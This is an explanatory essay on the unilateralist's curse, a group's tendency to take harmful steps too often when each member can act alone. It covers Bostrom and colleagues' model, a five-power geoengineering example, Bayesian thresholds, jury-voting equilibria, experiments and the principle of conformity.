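# Collective decision procedures against the unilateralist's curse

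## The unilateralist's curse and what a cure must do

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when each member can act alone on its own estimate. Such a step, called an initiative, affects everyone, whoever takes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, who named the problem, illustrate it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) with an imagined case from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

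The twentieth nation may be unselfish and may have studied the question as carefully as the others. But it alone decides the outcome, and it has the most optimistic view of the twenty.

Some historical cases roughly fit this pattern. Many people in mid-nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits. In 1859 one of them, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Other cases are harder to judge. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. The claim that groups err in a predictable direction rests on a model, since even the rabbit case shows only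 that one man made a bad decision.

### The model and the five-power case

Suppose that N actors can each undertake the initiative. Its true value to the common good, V*, is positive if it would make the world better off and negative if it would make the world worse off. Nobody knows V*, but each actor has an estimate equal to V* plus an error d. The errors are independent and have a mean of zero. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero and otherwise holds back.

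Take a harmful initiative, so that V* is negative. An actor wrongly favours it when the error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero, which means that d exceeds −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error comes out at x or below. The chance of a wrong "yes" from any one actor is then

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The world escapes the harm only if every actor holds back. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that someone acts is

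P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

As N grows, P approaches 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the article, proves this and gives the one exception, which occurs when errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that only an error above that limit would lead an actor to undertake it.

The five-power case illustrates the formulas. Any of the five powers can take the initiative alone, their errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the true value is either −1 or +1. If it is −1, a power wrongly favours the initiative when its error exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake and takes the initiative is 57.8%. If the true value is +1, someone acts unless all five underrate it by more than 1, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

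| Powers able to act alone | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 96.8% | over 99.99% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk passes 50% with four agents. Their formula gives 49.9%, so strictly it takes a fifth.)

Multiplying the true value by the chance of action gives an expected payoff of −0.58 for the harmful initiative and almost exactly +1 for the good one. If the two are equally likely, the average payoff per initiative is +0.21 with five powers, +0.34 with a single power, and +0.50 with perfect knowledge. Adding four powers as competent and well-meaning as the first therefore makes the world worse off.

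A true value of −1 is a hard test because the expected loss is greatest very close to it. At −2, someone acts in only 10.9% of cases, because mistakes that large are rare. At −0.5, someone acts in 84.2% of cases, but each mistake does less harm. These probabilities depend on the size of V* relative to the spread of the errors, so if V* stays at −1 and the standard deviation doubles, the chance of harm also rises to 84.2%. Greater uncertainty therefore increases the danger even when the stakes and the five powers stay the same.

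### What the result depends on

Selfishness plays no part in the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that a self-interested actor can also do damage, either because what benefits it hurts others or because it overestimates its own gain, but that is a separate problem with separate remedies. Much of the writing on AI races is about that separate problem. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, two states each choose their best response to the other, either pausing or racing towards superintelligence, and pausing is rational for a state once the catastrophic risk is high enough.

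The two problems are easy to confuse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for a race in which the more an actor fears ruin, the sooner it moves, provided that it rates its own work safer than its rival's. That stretches the term a good deal, because in the 2016 model the initiative has the same value whoever takes it, whereas an actor that hurries to act before a worse one believes the value depends on who acts.

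The curse does not require biased estimates either. In the five-power case, each power is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it. Optimism would make the problem worse, but general pessimism protects only partially. If all five powers underrate every initiative by half a unit on average, each wrongly favours the harmful one only 6.7% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them acts is still 29.2%. High individual reliability is not enough to protect a large group either. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, gives an example of ten organisations that are each right 90% of the time. The chance that all ten avoid the mistake is about 35%.

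The harm comes from selection, as it does in the winner's curse in auction theory. Several bidders estimate what an item is worth, their estimates scatter around the truth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Likewise, the highest of the five powers' estimates lies, on average, 1.16 above the true value. When the true value is −1, the most optimistic power will typically estimate a small positive value. As a group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, which is the basis of the jury theorem and of the case for voting, but its highest estimate moves further from the truth.

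The analogy is limited because a bidder wants a bargain for itself and bears the loss if it overpays, while a power in the five-power case wants what is best for everyone, and everyone bears the loss. But the analogy suggests a remedy. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding below their own estimates, and a power could likewise require a higher estimate before acting.

That possibility reveals an assumption that informal accounts often omit, which is that the actors in the model are naive and each consults only its own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that an altruist's choice to act matters only if nobody else acts, and that in this situation the others' restraint is evidence against the initiative. A fully rational actor would take that into account, so the 57.8% is a prediction about powers that do not reason this way. Whether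 real decision-makers reason this way is an empirical question.

The best evidence suggests that people who can act alone mostly don't hold back enough to avoid the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Participants often went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, and overall they acted too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act when acting looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. A handful of powers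 facing a decision of worldwide consequence would meet both conditions, which is mildly encouraging, though individuals in scenario studies and economic games differ greatly from governments.

The risk also depends on how independent the powers' errors are. If all five relied on the same flawed study and shared its error, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of harm would fall back to 15.9%. Real powers read some of the same evidence, so their errors partly overlap and 57.8% probably overstates their risk. Sharing an error removes the extra mistakes that come from having five actors, but it also removes any chance that four of them could correct the fifth.

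### Irreversible steps and spoilers

In the model, the initiative happens once and cannot be undone. If a step can be undone, the curse is milder, but the group still wastes resources on reversing mistakes, may notice the damage late, and could end up with some members repeatedly taking the step and others repeatedly undoing it. When a step is irreversible, the group can reconsider a decision to hold back but not a decision to act, so each new review is another opportunity for an irreversible mistake. If the harmful initiative in the five-power case comes up for decision three times, and each power forms a new and independent estimate each time, the chance that someone has acted by the end is 92.5%. The true figure would be lower, because new estimates are rarely independent of the old ones.

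Group decisions can also lean towards inaction. In the spoiler case, any one actor can block an initiative, so good ones fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues take their example from Norse mythology, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it has the same structure. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If all five powers have to agree, a good initiative worth +1 goes ahead only 42.2% of the time, because the most pessimistic power decides for everyone. A harmful one goes ahead about once in ten thousand cases.

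A cure can therefore fail in two ways, by letting harm through or by blocking good. Economists had worked out this trade-off for business projects decades earlier. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares a "polyarchy", in which either of two people can approve a project, with a "hierarchy", in which both have to. If each person approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p), which is the formula for P above with N set to 2, and the hierarchy accepts it with probability p². With the error rates of the five-power case, the polyarchy accepts 29.2% of bad projects and 97.5% of good ones, while the hierarchy accepts 2.5% of bad projects and 70.8% of good ones. The better arrangement depends on how common good projects are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Letting anyone try can be better where failures do little harm and are easy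 to reverse.

Under a k-of-n rule, an initiative goes ahead only if at least k of the n members approve. Free unilateral action amounts to k = 1 and a consensus rule to k = n, with a range of rules in between. Raising k makes the group less likely to go ahead with a harmful initiative but more likely to block a beneficial one.

Bostrom and colleagues say that a policy lifts the curse if, supposing everyone in such situations follows it, one should expect beforehand that it will remove any surplus or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise cause. This standard concerns bias, so a policy can meet it and still lead to many mistakes. In one of their examples, the tallest member of the group decides alone, using his or her own estimate. That lifts the curse, but in the five-power case it would still allow 15.9% of harmful initiatives and block 15.9% of good ones. Comparing procedures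 therefore requires both error rates and some idea of what happens when not everyone follows the policy.

### Powers with no authority above them

The problem may be less severe in ordinary politics than the model implies. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but questions how often it matters in practice. He finds it hard to imagine a single city starting a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world. Experience suggests there would instead be long, tedious negotiations in which the parties share information and estimates until at least the powerful ones grudgingly accept a result. Some decisions are also subject to later safeguards. For example, a researcher who finds a promising anti-malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch the dangers.

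Armstrong makes three exceptions: small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies. He places future AI in all three. His reasoning about extreme disasters fits the model. There is little data on them, so conclusions depend heavily on which theory an actor prefers, and estimates spread out. A wider spread raised the figure for the five powers from 57.8% to 84.2%.

The problem is hardest when those exceptions apply and the actors have no shared authority, meaning a body above them that can make them obey a decision. A post-AGI power is a state, company or AI-governed body that commands AI at or above human level and can take steps with worldwide effects. Several such powers might exist without a shared authority, and national law is no substitute for one. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if every company defers to its own government, the curse reappears among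 nations, because the nation with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to permit it.

Under these conditions, a procedure may need up to four things that a well-run committee takes for granted: knowledge of who can act, honest reports, shared values and compliance.

A vote needs a list of voters, and an actor who wants to set a suitably cautious threshold for acting needs at least a rough count of the others who could act. Neither is always available. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that the fission of uranium released more neutrons than had triggered it, which pointed to a chain reaction and an explosive of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments and could release the same information, but he could not be sure. He first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he confided in colleagues,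 and Bostrom et al. say that choice set off the British bomb project.

Honest reports matter in any procedure that counts, averages or discusses the powers' estimates. A power that badly wants the initiative can inflate its estimate, and one that fears it can understate its own. Explaining an estimate may also require even a sincere power to disclose the knowledge whose release is in dispute.

The model also assumes that V* is the same number for everybody. If the powers want different things, a "yes" from one of them may be correct by its own standards, and better evidence won't change it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell such a "yes" from a mistaken one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council reflect national interests and others reflect honest differences about the common good. Governments tend to defend both kinds by appealing to the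 common good.

A cure requires compliance, which the paper's standard of success assumes by asking what happens if everyone follows the policy. The paper does consider a group in which one member won't comply. Five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project, and four agree to hold a majority vote and abide by it. The fifth wants to vote but has already resolved to go ahead whatever the result. The paper discusses whether it would be fair to let that nation vote, but the more urgent problem for the rest of the world is that the vote doesn't bind that nation. In the five-power case, a lone holdout that acts on its own estimate will carry out the harmful initiative 15.9% of the time, however well the other four decide, and a holdout that has decided in advance to go ahead will do so every time.

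## Bayesian updating on others' restraint

A power can correct for the curse without coordinating with the others. In the five-power case, its choice changes the outcome only when the other four hold back, because the initiative happens if any of them goes ahead. It can therefore estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that the other four all judged against it. This estimate will be lower than its original one, because four unfavourable judgments are evidence that the original was too high.

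Bostrom and colleagues take this reasoning from auctions, where a rational bidder offers what the item would be worth if its bid turned out to be the highest. Auction theorists call this bid shading. A power that can act alone is decisive when it is the most optimistic of the group, so it should value the initiative on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. In the spoiler case, a power is decisive when it is the most pessimistic, so it should assume that all the others are in favour.

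### How high the bar should be

Suppose that all N powers follow the same rule and act only if their estimates exceed a threshold T. A power that holds back then has an estimate below T. The right threshold is the estimate at which a power is indifferent between acting and holding back, once it supposes that all the others are below T:

E[V* | own estimate = T, the other N − 1 estimates below T] = 0

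The left side is the expected true value given the conditions after the bar. A power should act if its estimate is higher than T, because the expected value is then positive, and hold back if its estimate is lower.

To solve this for the five powers, we need a prior, meaning a view of the initiative before anyone has studied it. Let good (+1) and harmful (−1) be equally likely. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an estimate of x multiplies the odds that the initiative is good by e^(2x). Another power holds back with probability F(T − 1) if the initiative is good and F(T + 1) if it is harmful, where F(x) is again the probability of an error of x or less. Since the gain and the loss are the same size, the expected value is zero when the odds are even:

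e^(2T) × [F(T − 1) / F(T + 1)]^4 = 1

The solution is T = 1.14. A power with exactly this estimate would be 91% confident, on its own evidence, that the initiative is good. But any other power's estimate would fall short of 1.14 in 98.4% of cases if the initiative were harmful and in only 55.6% if it were good. Each power that holds back therefore multiplies the odds that the initiative is good by 0.565, and four of them together cut the odds to about a tenth, which lowers the probability from 91% to 50%.

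If all five powers use this threshold, someone takes the harmful initiative 7.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% without the correction. Someone takes the good initiative 94.7% of the time. The average payoff per initiative rises from +0.21 to +0.43, compared with +0.34 for a single power and +0.50 with perfect knowledge. The spoiler case works the same way with the signs reversed. If each power vetoes only when its estimate is below −1.14, a good initiative survives 92.2% of the time instead of 42.2%.

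Bostrom and colleagues report thresholds of 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four when the true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The thresholds are almost identical when the true value is instead −1 or +1 with equal probability, a distribution with the same mean and variance.

| Powers | Threshold | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead | Average payoff with the threshold | Average payoff without it |
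|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 84.1% | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12.1% | 89.7% | +0.39 | +0.34 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 8.7% | 93.7% | +0.42 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 7.8% | 94.7% | +0.43 | +0.21 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 3.6% | 98.2% | +0.47 | +0.02 |

With the threshold, extra powers make the world better off instead of worse off, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very strong evidence for a good initiative.

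Estimating the inputs to this calculation is harder than doing the arithmetic. Bostrom and colleagues point out that every agent in their example knows the prior and the spread of the errors, and knows that the errors are independent and that the others use the same rule. An agent also needs at least an estimate of how many others there are. If each of the five powers thinks it has only one rival and uses a threshold of 0.54, the harmful initiative goes ahead 27.5% of the time. If each thinks it has nineteen rivals and uses 1.90, this falls to 0.9%, but the group misses more than a third of good initiatives. The right threshold also depends on the prior, and is 1.39 if harmful initiatives are three times as common as good ones. If the powers have read the same flawed study, the others' agreement or disagreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes, and the threshold should be lower.

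Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this method might typically be infeasible, because people are at best approximately rational and the value of a real initiative is rarely available as a number that can be compared with others. That seems right for the exact calculation. But a power that merely demands much stronger evidence when it could be acting alone gets some of the benefit, and even the five powers that undercounted their rivals halved the risk of harm.

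### When the evidence is only yes or no

To use the threshold, each power must know how favourable its evidence is. Often a government has only a verdict, for or against, and some idea of how reliable its advisers are. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analysed strategic voting by jurors who have to be unanimous. The same reasoning applies to unilateral action, where the rule is reversed and one "yes" is enough.

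Let there be n agents. The initiative is good or bad with equal probability, the stakes are equal either way, and each agent gets a private signal that is correct with probability p. Suppose that every agent acts if its signal is favourable. An agent with a favourable signal is decisive only if the n − 1 others all had unfavourable ones. Its own signal cancels one of theirs, which leaves n − 2 signals against the initiative, so the probability that the initiative is good is

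1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With 15 agents and 75% accuracy, this is less than one in a million. The agent should hold back, so a group in which everyone follows their own signal is not in equilibrium, because an agent could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

Always holding back does not solve the problem either. If all the others hold back regardless of their signals, their restraint provides no information about the initiative. An agent with a favourable signal then has only its own evidence, which makes it 75% confident that the initiative is good, so it should act. If everyone reasons this way, they all follow their signals again.

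The way out is to randomise. Suppose that an agent with an unfavourable signal holds back and an agent with a favourable one acts with probability a. Another agent then holds back with probability 1 − ap if the initiative is good and 1 − a(1 − p) if it is bad. For an agent to be willing to randomise, acting and holding back have to be equally good, which requires that

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − ap) / (1 − a(1 − p))]^(n − 1) = 1

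With 15 agents whose signals are 75% accurate, each agent acts on a favourable signal with probability a = 14.5%. The bad initiative then goes ahead 42.6% of the time and the good one 82.3%.

Adding agents hardly helps. As n grows, a shrinks in proportion, and the product of n and a approaches a constant:

λ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With p at 75%, λ is about 2.2. As the group grows, the chance that nobody takes the bad initiative approaches e^(−λ(1 − p)), or 57.7%, so the chance that someone takes it approaches 42.3%. With naive agents it would approach 100%. The chance that someone takes the good initiative approaches 80.8%. If a good initiative is worth +1 and a bad one −1, the group's average payoff is about +0.19, which is still lower than the +0.25 that one agent would achieve by deciding for everybody on the same 75% signal.

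This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the table because the evidence differs in how strong it can be. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) allows signals of any strength instead of just two. It proves that under a unanimity rule the chance of a mistake does not shrink to zero as the jury grows, provided that no juror can become arbitrarily sure of guilt or innocence. Normally distributed errors break that condition. An estimate of 3 amounts to odds of about 400 to 1, and higher estimates mean higher odds, so the powers in the table can wait for overwhelming evidence.

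That assumption is generous for an unprecedented initiative. When a power's assessment comes out three standard deviations above what it would otherwise expect, an error in the assessment is a more likely explanation than an exceptionally good initiative. If the five powers had only yes-or-no verdicts, each right 84.1% of the time as in the five-power case, then in equilibrium the harmful initiative would go ahead 31.7% of the time and the good one 91.5% of the time. The average payoff would be +0.30, which is worse than letting one power decide. So nearly half of the reduction in how often the harmful initiative goes ahead, from 57.8% to 7.8%, depends on powers knowing how strong their evidence is and on that evidence sometimes being very strong.

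### Why a well-meaning power would keep to the rule

A rule that nobody enforces is useful only if the agents want to follow it. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) shows that they would under strict conditions. The agents must have the same preferences, be equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and be unable to communicate. Because they are identical, they all adopt the same strategy. Armstrong proves that the best strategy they can share is also a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the expected result by departing from it alone.

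The proof starts from the probability that nobody acts, which is a product with one factor for each agent. Expected payoff is therefore linear in any single agent's probabilities. Because the agents are identical, a small change by one of them has the same effect as a change 1/n as large by all of them. If the shared strategy is already the best available, no small change by everyone can help, so no small change by one agent can help either. Linearity extends this to large changes by one agent, because they have the same effect per unit as small ones.

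Unlike a vote or a treaty, this approach needs no one to police five powers that care about the same thing, since each already has the right reasons to hold back. It offers no protection against a power with different aims, and the theorem compares only cases where every agent uses the same strategy. Armstrong thinks it plausible that agents with different roles could do better. The yes-or-no case confirms this, since appointing one agent to decide works better than having everyone randomise.

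Armstrong also proved that the equilibrium is weak whenever the best strategy involves randomising, so a single agent can change its probabilities without affecting the expected payoff. In the group of 15, suppose one agent stops randomising and acts on every favourable signal. The bad initiative then goes ahead 55.3% of the time instead of 42.6%, but the good one goes ahead 95.0% instead of 82.3%, and the average payoff stays at +0.20. If a second agent does the same, the average payoff falls to +0.17. The first agent to drift back to its old habits does no harm on average, so it has no reason to correct itself. Any other agent that thinks it is the only one drifting also has no reason to correct itself.

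The five-power threshold is more robust. Duggan and Martinelli found that when signals are continuous, only a juror exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, and the probability of being exactly there is zero. A power with an estimate of 1.3 has a definite reason to act, and one with an estimate of 1.0 has a definite reason not to.

Their analysis also contains a less desirable equilibrium. When conviction doesn't require a unanimous vote, it is an equilibrium for all jurors to vote to convict regardless of the evidence, since no single juror can then change the verdict. Similarly, each power may go ahead because it expects the others to. None of them is selfish or mistaken about what the others will do. Armstrong's theorem shows that the good equilibrium is stable once reached, but well-meaning powers that start out expecting someone else to go ahead anyway have no reason to move towards it.

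A power can make the correction alone, but most of the benefit comes only when its rivals make it too. If four powers use the 1.14 threshold and the fifth acts on any estimate above zero, the harmful initiative goes ahead 21.2% of the time. That is nearly three times the rate under full adoption but much less than the 57.8% rate when all five are naive. If only one power corrects itself, its best threshold is 3.34, which means it almost never acts, and the harmful initiative still goes ahead 49.9% of the time.

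### Imagined and observed restraint

In all of these calculations, a power doesn't know whether the others have held back. It assumes they have, because otherwise its choice makes no difference. But when an initiative has been possible for years and nobody has taken it, the power knows that the others have held back.

A power that already uses the right threshold should not become more cautious on learning that the other four have considered the initiative and declined. The threshold of 1.14 was calculated on the assumption that they declined, so raising it would count the same evidence twice. A power that has been relying on its own estimate, however, should become much less confident that the initiative is good. Each refusal is stronger evidence if the others are naive and would have acted on any positive estimate. It then multiplies the odds that the initiative is good by 0.189, compared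 with 0.565 if they were already using the 1.14 threshold.

Continued restraint adds evidence only if the others re-examine the initiative, so ten years in which nobody does so add nothing to the evidence from their original decisions. Four naive powers that have each examined the initiative once and declined would outweigh any estimate below 3.34. If all four re-examine it with new, independent evidence and decline again, that threshold doubles to 6.67.

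Silence can also mean that a rival was unable to act. If two of the four silent powers never had the means to take the initiative, the estimate needed to overrule the rest falls from 3.34 to 1.67. A power can also make the opposite mistake and overlook evidence by counting only its present rivals. Bostrom and colleagues mention agents who could have acquired the ability to act but stopped developing it because they judged the initiative a bad idea. They no longer count among those able to act, yet their decision is the same kind of evidence as a refusal, and perhaps better evidence if they gave up something valuable.

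Secrecy makes restraint hard to see. When Rotblat kept quiet about fission in 1939, others had plausibly done the same for similar reasons, according to Bostrom and colleagues. To him, their silence would have looked just like that of scientists who had noticed nothing. He eventually spoke because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, a threat he later believed he had overestimated. A power can also mistakenly believe that a rival has held back when the rival has already taken the initiative in secret.

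Others' restraint is evidence about V* only to the extent that those who held back would have acted if they had thought well of the initiative. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided not to divulge it. The magazine staff who published it could see these decades of restraint. But a government with such a weapon has its own reasons for keeping others from getting it, whatever it thinks about the common good. The staff could reasonably have given that restraint less weight for this reason, though not zero.

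Restraint can also spread by imitation, which economists call herding. Suppose one naive power examines the initiative and declines, and three more decline because the first did. Only one judgment has been made, and a fifth power needs an estimate of 0.83 to outweigh it. If the fifth power mistakes the four refusals for independent judgments, it will require an estimate of 3.34 and block many good initiatives.

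Waiting can produce the same illusion even when nobody has decided against the initiative. Suppose that all five powers lean towards it, but each waits to see whether the others know something it doesn't. Nobody acts in the first year, so each mistakes the others' delay for doubt and becomes more reluctant in the second. This strategic delay is safe if the initiative is harmful, but wasteful if it is good. In either case, a public refusal with reasons is more useful than silence because it shows that somebody has assessed the initiative and reached a conclusion.

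### Whether people reason this way

The evidence on whether people make these inferences is divided and seems to depend on the setting. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports an experiment in which groups of three or six made a jury-like decision. When conviction required unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. Voting this way is sometimes right, because under unanimity a person's vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. The theory explained individual behaviour well and group decisions less well.

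In *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, Cox (2014) obtained a much less encouraging result with a more complicated game. Participants in groups of five each saw one number between 0 and 100, and a joint project was worth the average of the five numbers. Each participant then chose between joining the project and keeping a guaranteed sum. In one version, the project went ahead only if at least four people joined, so going ahead was a sign of higher value. In another, it went ahead only if no more than two joined, so going ahead was a sign of lower value. This second version is the closer parallel to the unilateralist's curse. In a third version, the project's value to each participant didn't depend on the others' numbers, so participants could infer nothing about it from the others' choices.

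Cox could not distinguish participants' behaviour in the good-news version from their behaviour in the version with nothing to infer, although the right inference would have led them to behave very differently in the three versions. In the bad-news version, they joined too often at every price. Cox estimated that 36% of them played as though other people's choices contained no information, which was the most common pattern, and that 13% played the equilibrium strategy. Some of that 13% may have matched the strategy by chance, since about a quarter of participants appeared to play the good-news equilibrium strategy in the version where it had no rationale. Participants showed little sign of learning over twenty rounds with full feedback.

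Economists call beliefs of this kind "cursed", after the winner's curse, but such beliefs do not explain all of Cox's results. At the highest price, participants also joined too often when there was nothing to infer and joining could not be profitable on average, so some of the excess was error. Still, comparing the versions isolates the inference, and participants seem not to have made it.

Oil companies did better. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied US federal auctions of offshore leases between 1954 and 1970. The bidders had paid for noisy but equally informative surveys of how much oil and gas a tract might hold. Using later records of what each tract was worth, the economists found that companies had largely bid as they should if they understood that winning is bad news about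 a tract's value.

The oil companies bid repeatedly and lost their own money when they overpaid, advantages that the five powers would lack. A government deciding on an irreversible step with worldwide effects might face such a choice only once, with no earlier mistakes to learn from. Its staff may be as able as the companies' specialists, but the experiments with ordinary participants are probably a better guide to what happens when nobody has yet learned from making the error.

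People find the inference easier when they can see what others have done. Cox notes that in experiments where an informed person contributes to a project first, uninformed people who move second respond to what that choice implies about the project's value. The difficulty is imagining a choice one hasn't seen. Rivals wouldn't have to imagine each other's refusals if powers announced them, but this would only work if the rivals believed the announcements.

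## The principle of conformity and its critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for actors who can't do the Bayesian calculation or can't find out what their rivals have decided. Under this principle, anyone who cares about the common good and can act or block alone should become less likely to do so. The reduction should be just large enough that, if everyone made it, it should be expected to lift the curse.

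In the five-power case, if half of all initiatives are good, naive powers go ahead with 79% of all initiatives, good and bad. Under the principle of conformity, this share should fall to about 50%. The Bayesian threshold of 1.14 lowers it to 51%.

A group can go ahead with the right number of initiatives and still choose the wrong ones. The five powers could also reach 50% by rolling dice, with each power acting on a favourable estimate only 31% of the time. The harmful initiative would then go ahead 22% of the time and the good one 78%. The average payoff would be +0.28, compared with +0.43 with the threshold and +0.34 if one power decided for everyone. The principle permits either method, so the payoff depends heavily on how the powers comply with it.

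### Three routes to compliance

The most obvious procedure is deliberation, in which the actors share their data and reasoning until they agree. Bostrom and colleagues call this a first line of defence, but it takes time and money, and it doesn't work when the actors can't identify one another or can't safely share what they know. People also often still disagree about a project after a thorough briefing and a long discussion.

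Actors can also adjust their own beliefs, and the Bayesian threshold lets them do this without communicating. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who start from the same prior can't disagree if they have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. The curse would then disappear, but real governments don't start from the same prior, and each would need to believe the others' reports. Without communication, rational adjustment still leaves a good deal of error, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that even perfectly rational altruists would do far better by voting.

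Under the third route, a power may remain convinced that the initiative is good, and argue for it, but it lets the group decide whether anyone goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

A power that is sure of its own judgment may still have reason to defer to the majority. In a 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues draw a parallel with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which holds that a person should normally accept an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. A power in the five-power case wants to avoid harmful initiatives. It misjudges one 15.9% of the time, whereas a majority of the five does so 3.1% of the time, so deferring serves its own goal. Some moral theories could go further and treat deference in these situations as a duty. One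 is rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

The second half of the slogan matters as much as the first, because a majority is more reliable than one power only if its members think for themselves. If four powers adopt the opinion of the fifth, the majority is again wrong 15.9% of the time. In practice people blur the distinction between deferring in action and deferring in belief. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry, *Unilateralist’s curse*, suggests a norm of deferring to the "beliefs or actions" of other members, which would allow the kind of deference that makes a group's agreement worthless as evidence.

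Even a group that understands the distinction may find it hard to maintain. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) analyses groups whose members want each other's approval. Members can see who is judging independently, because doing so involves asking for justifications, probing premises and testing alternatives. This carries less stigma when many members do it, so the wish for approval can sustain a questioning culture. The same wish can also trap members into no longer forming independent judgments, even though nobody is hostile to such judgments. A government that always defers in action might likewise lose interest in paying for its own assessments. This is a conjecture, but it suggests that governments should have to publish their reasons even when they intend to comply.

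### Three norms for deferring in action

Bostrom and colleagues offer three norms for this last route and suggest that a group combine them according to circumstances.

1. Defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if universal deference to them would lift the curse.
2. Promote a majority vote among those able to take the initiative, obey the result and encourage others to obey it.
3. Take the initiative only if you judge that such a vote would approve it.

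The first norm has the advantage that people may already support the institutions it relies on. These institutions need not be laws. After two studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice before publishing them. Editors used the procedure again after two studies showed how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. But some institutions are biased, and there is no institution to defer to on many international questions.

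The second norm creates a procedure where none exists. It requires much communication and coordination, as did the negotiated pause on recombinant DNA research that led to the Asilomar conference of 1975. The third norm requires neither, so it appeals to powers that distrust each other or want to keep the initiative secret.

### Predicting a vote that nobody holds

The third norm works only if a power knows something about its rivals' views. Suppose good and harmful initiatives are equally likely, and each of the five powers has only its own estimate to go on. A power whose estimate is above zero thinks the initiative is probably good, so it expects most of the others to think so too. Each power would then predict a favourable majority exactly when it was in favour itself. The norm would change nothing, and the harmful initiative would still go ahead 57.8% of the time.

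If every power knew the others' views perfectly, the norm would give the same result as a real vote, and the figure would be 3.1%. Most cases will lie somewhere in between. Bostrom and colleagues mention the likely error, which is that each actor overestimates how far the others agree with it. One way to model this is to let a power's guess at a rival's estimate fall between the truth and its own estimate:

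guess = (1 − w) × rival's estimate + w × own estimate

The weight w measures how strongly a power projects its own opinion onto the others. The most optimistic power is the one most likely to expect a majority. It needs three favourable votes out of five, so it goes ahead if it believes that the third-highest estimate is above zero:

(1 − w) × third-highest estimate + w × highest estimate > 0

| Weight on own opinion (w) | Harmful initiative goes ahead |
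|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 40% |
| 1 | 57.8% |

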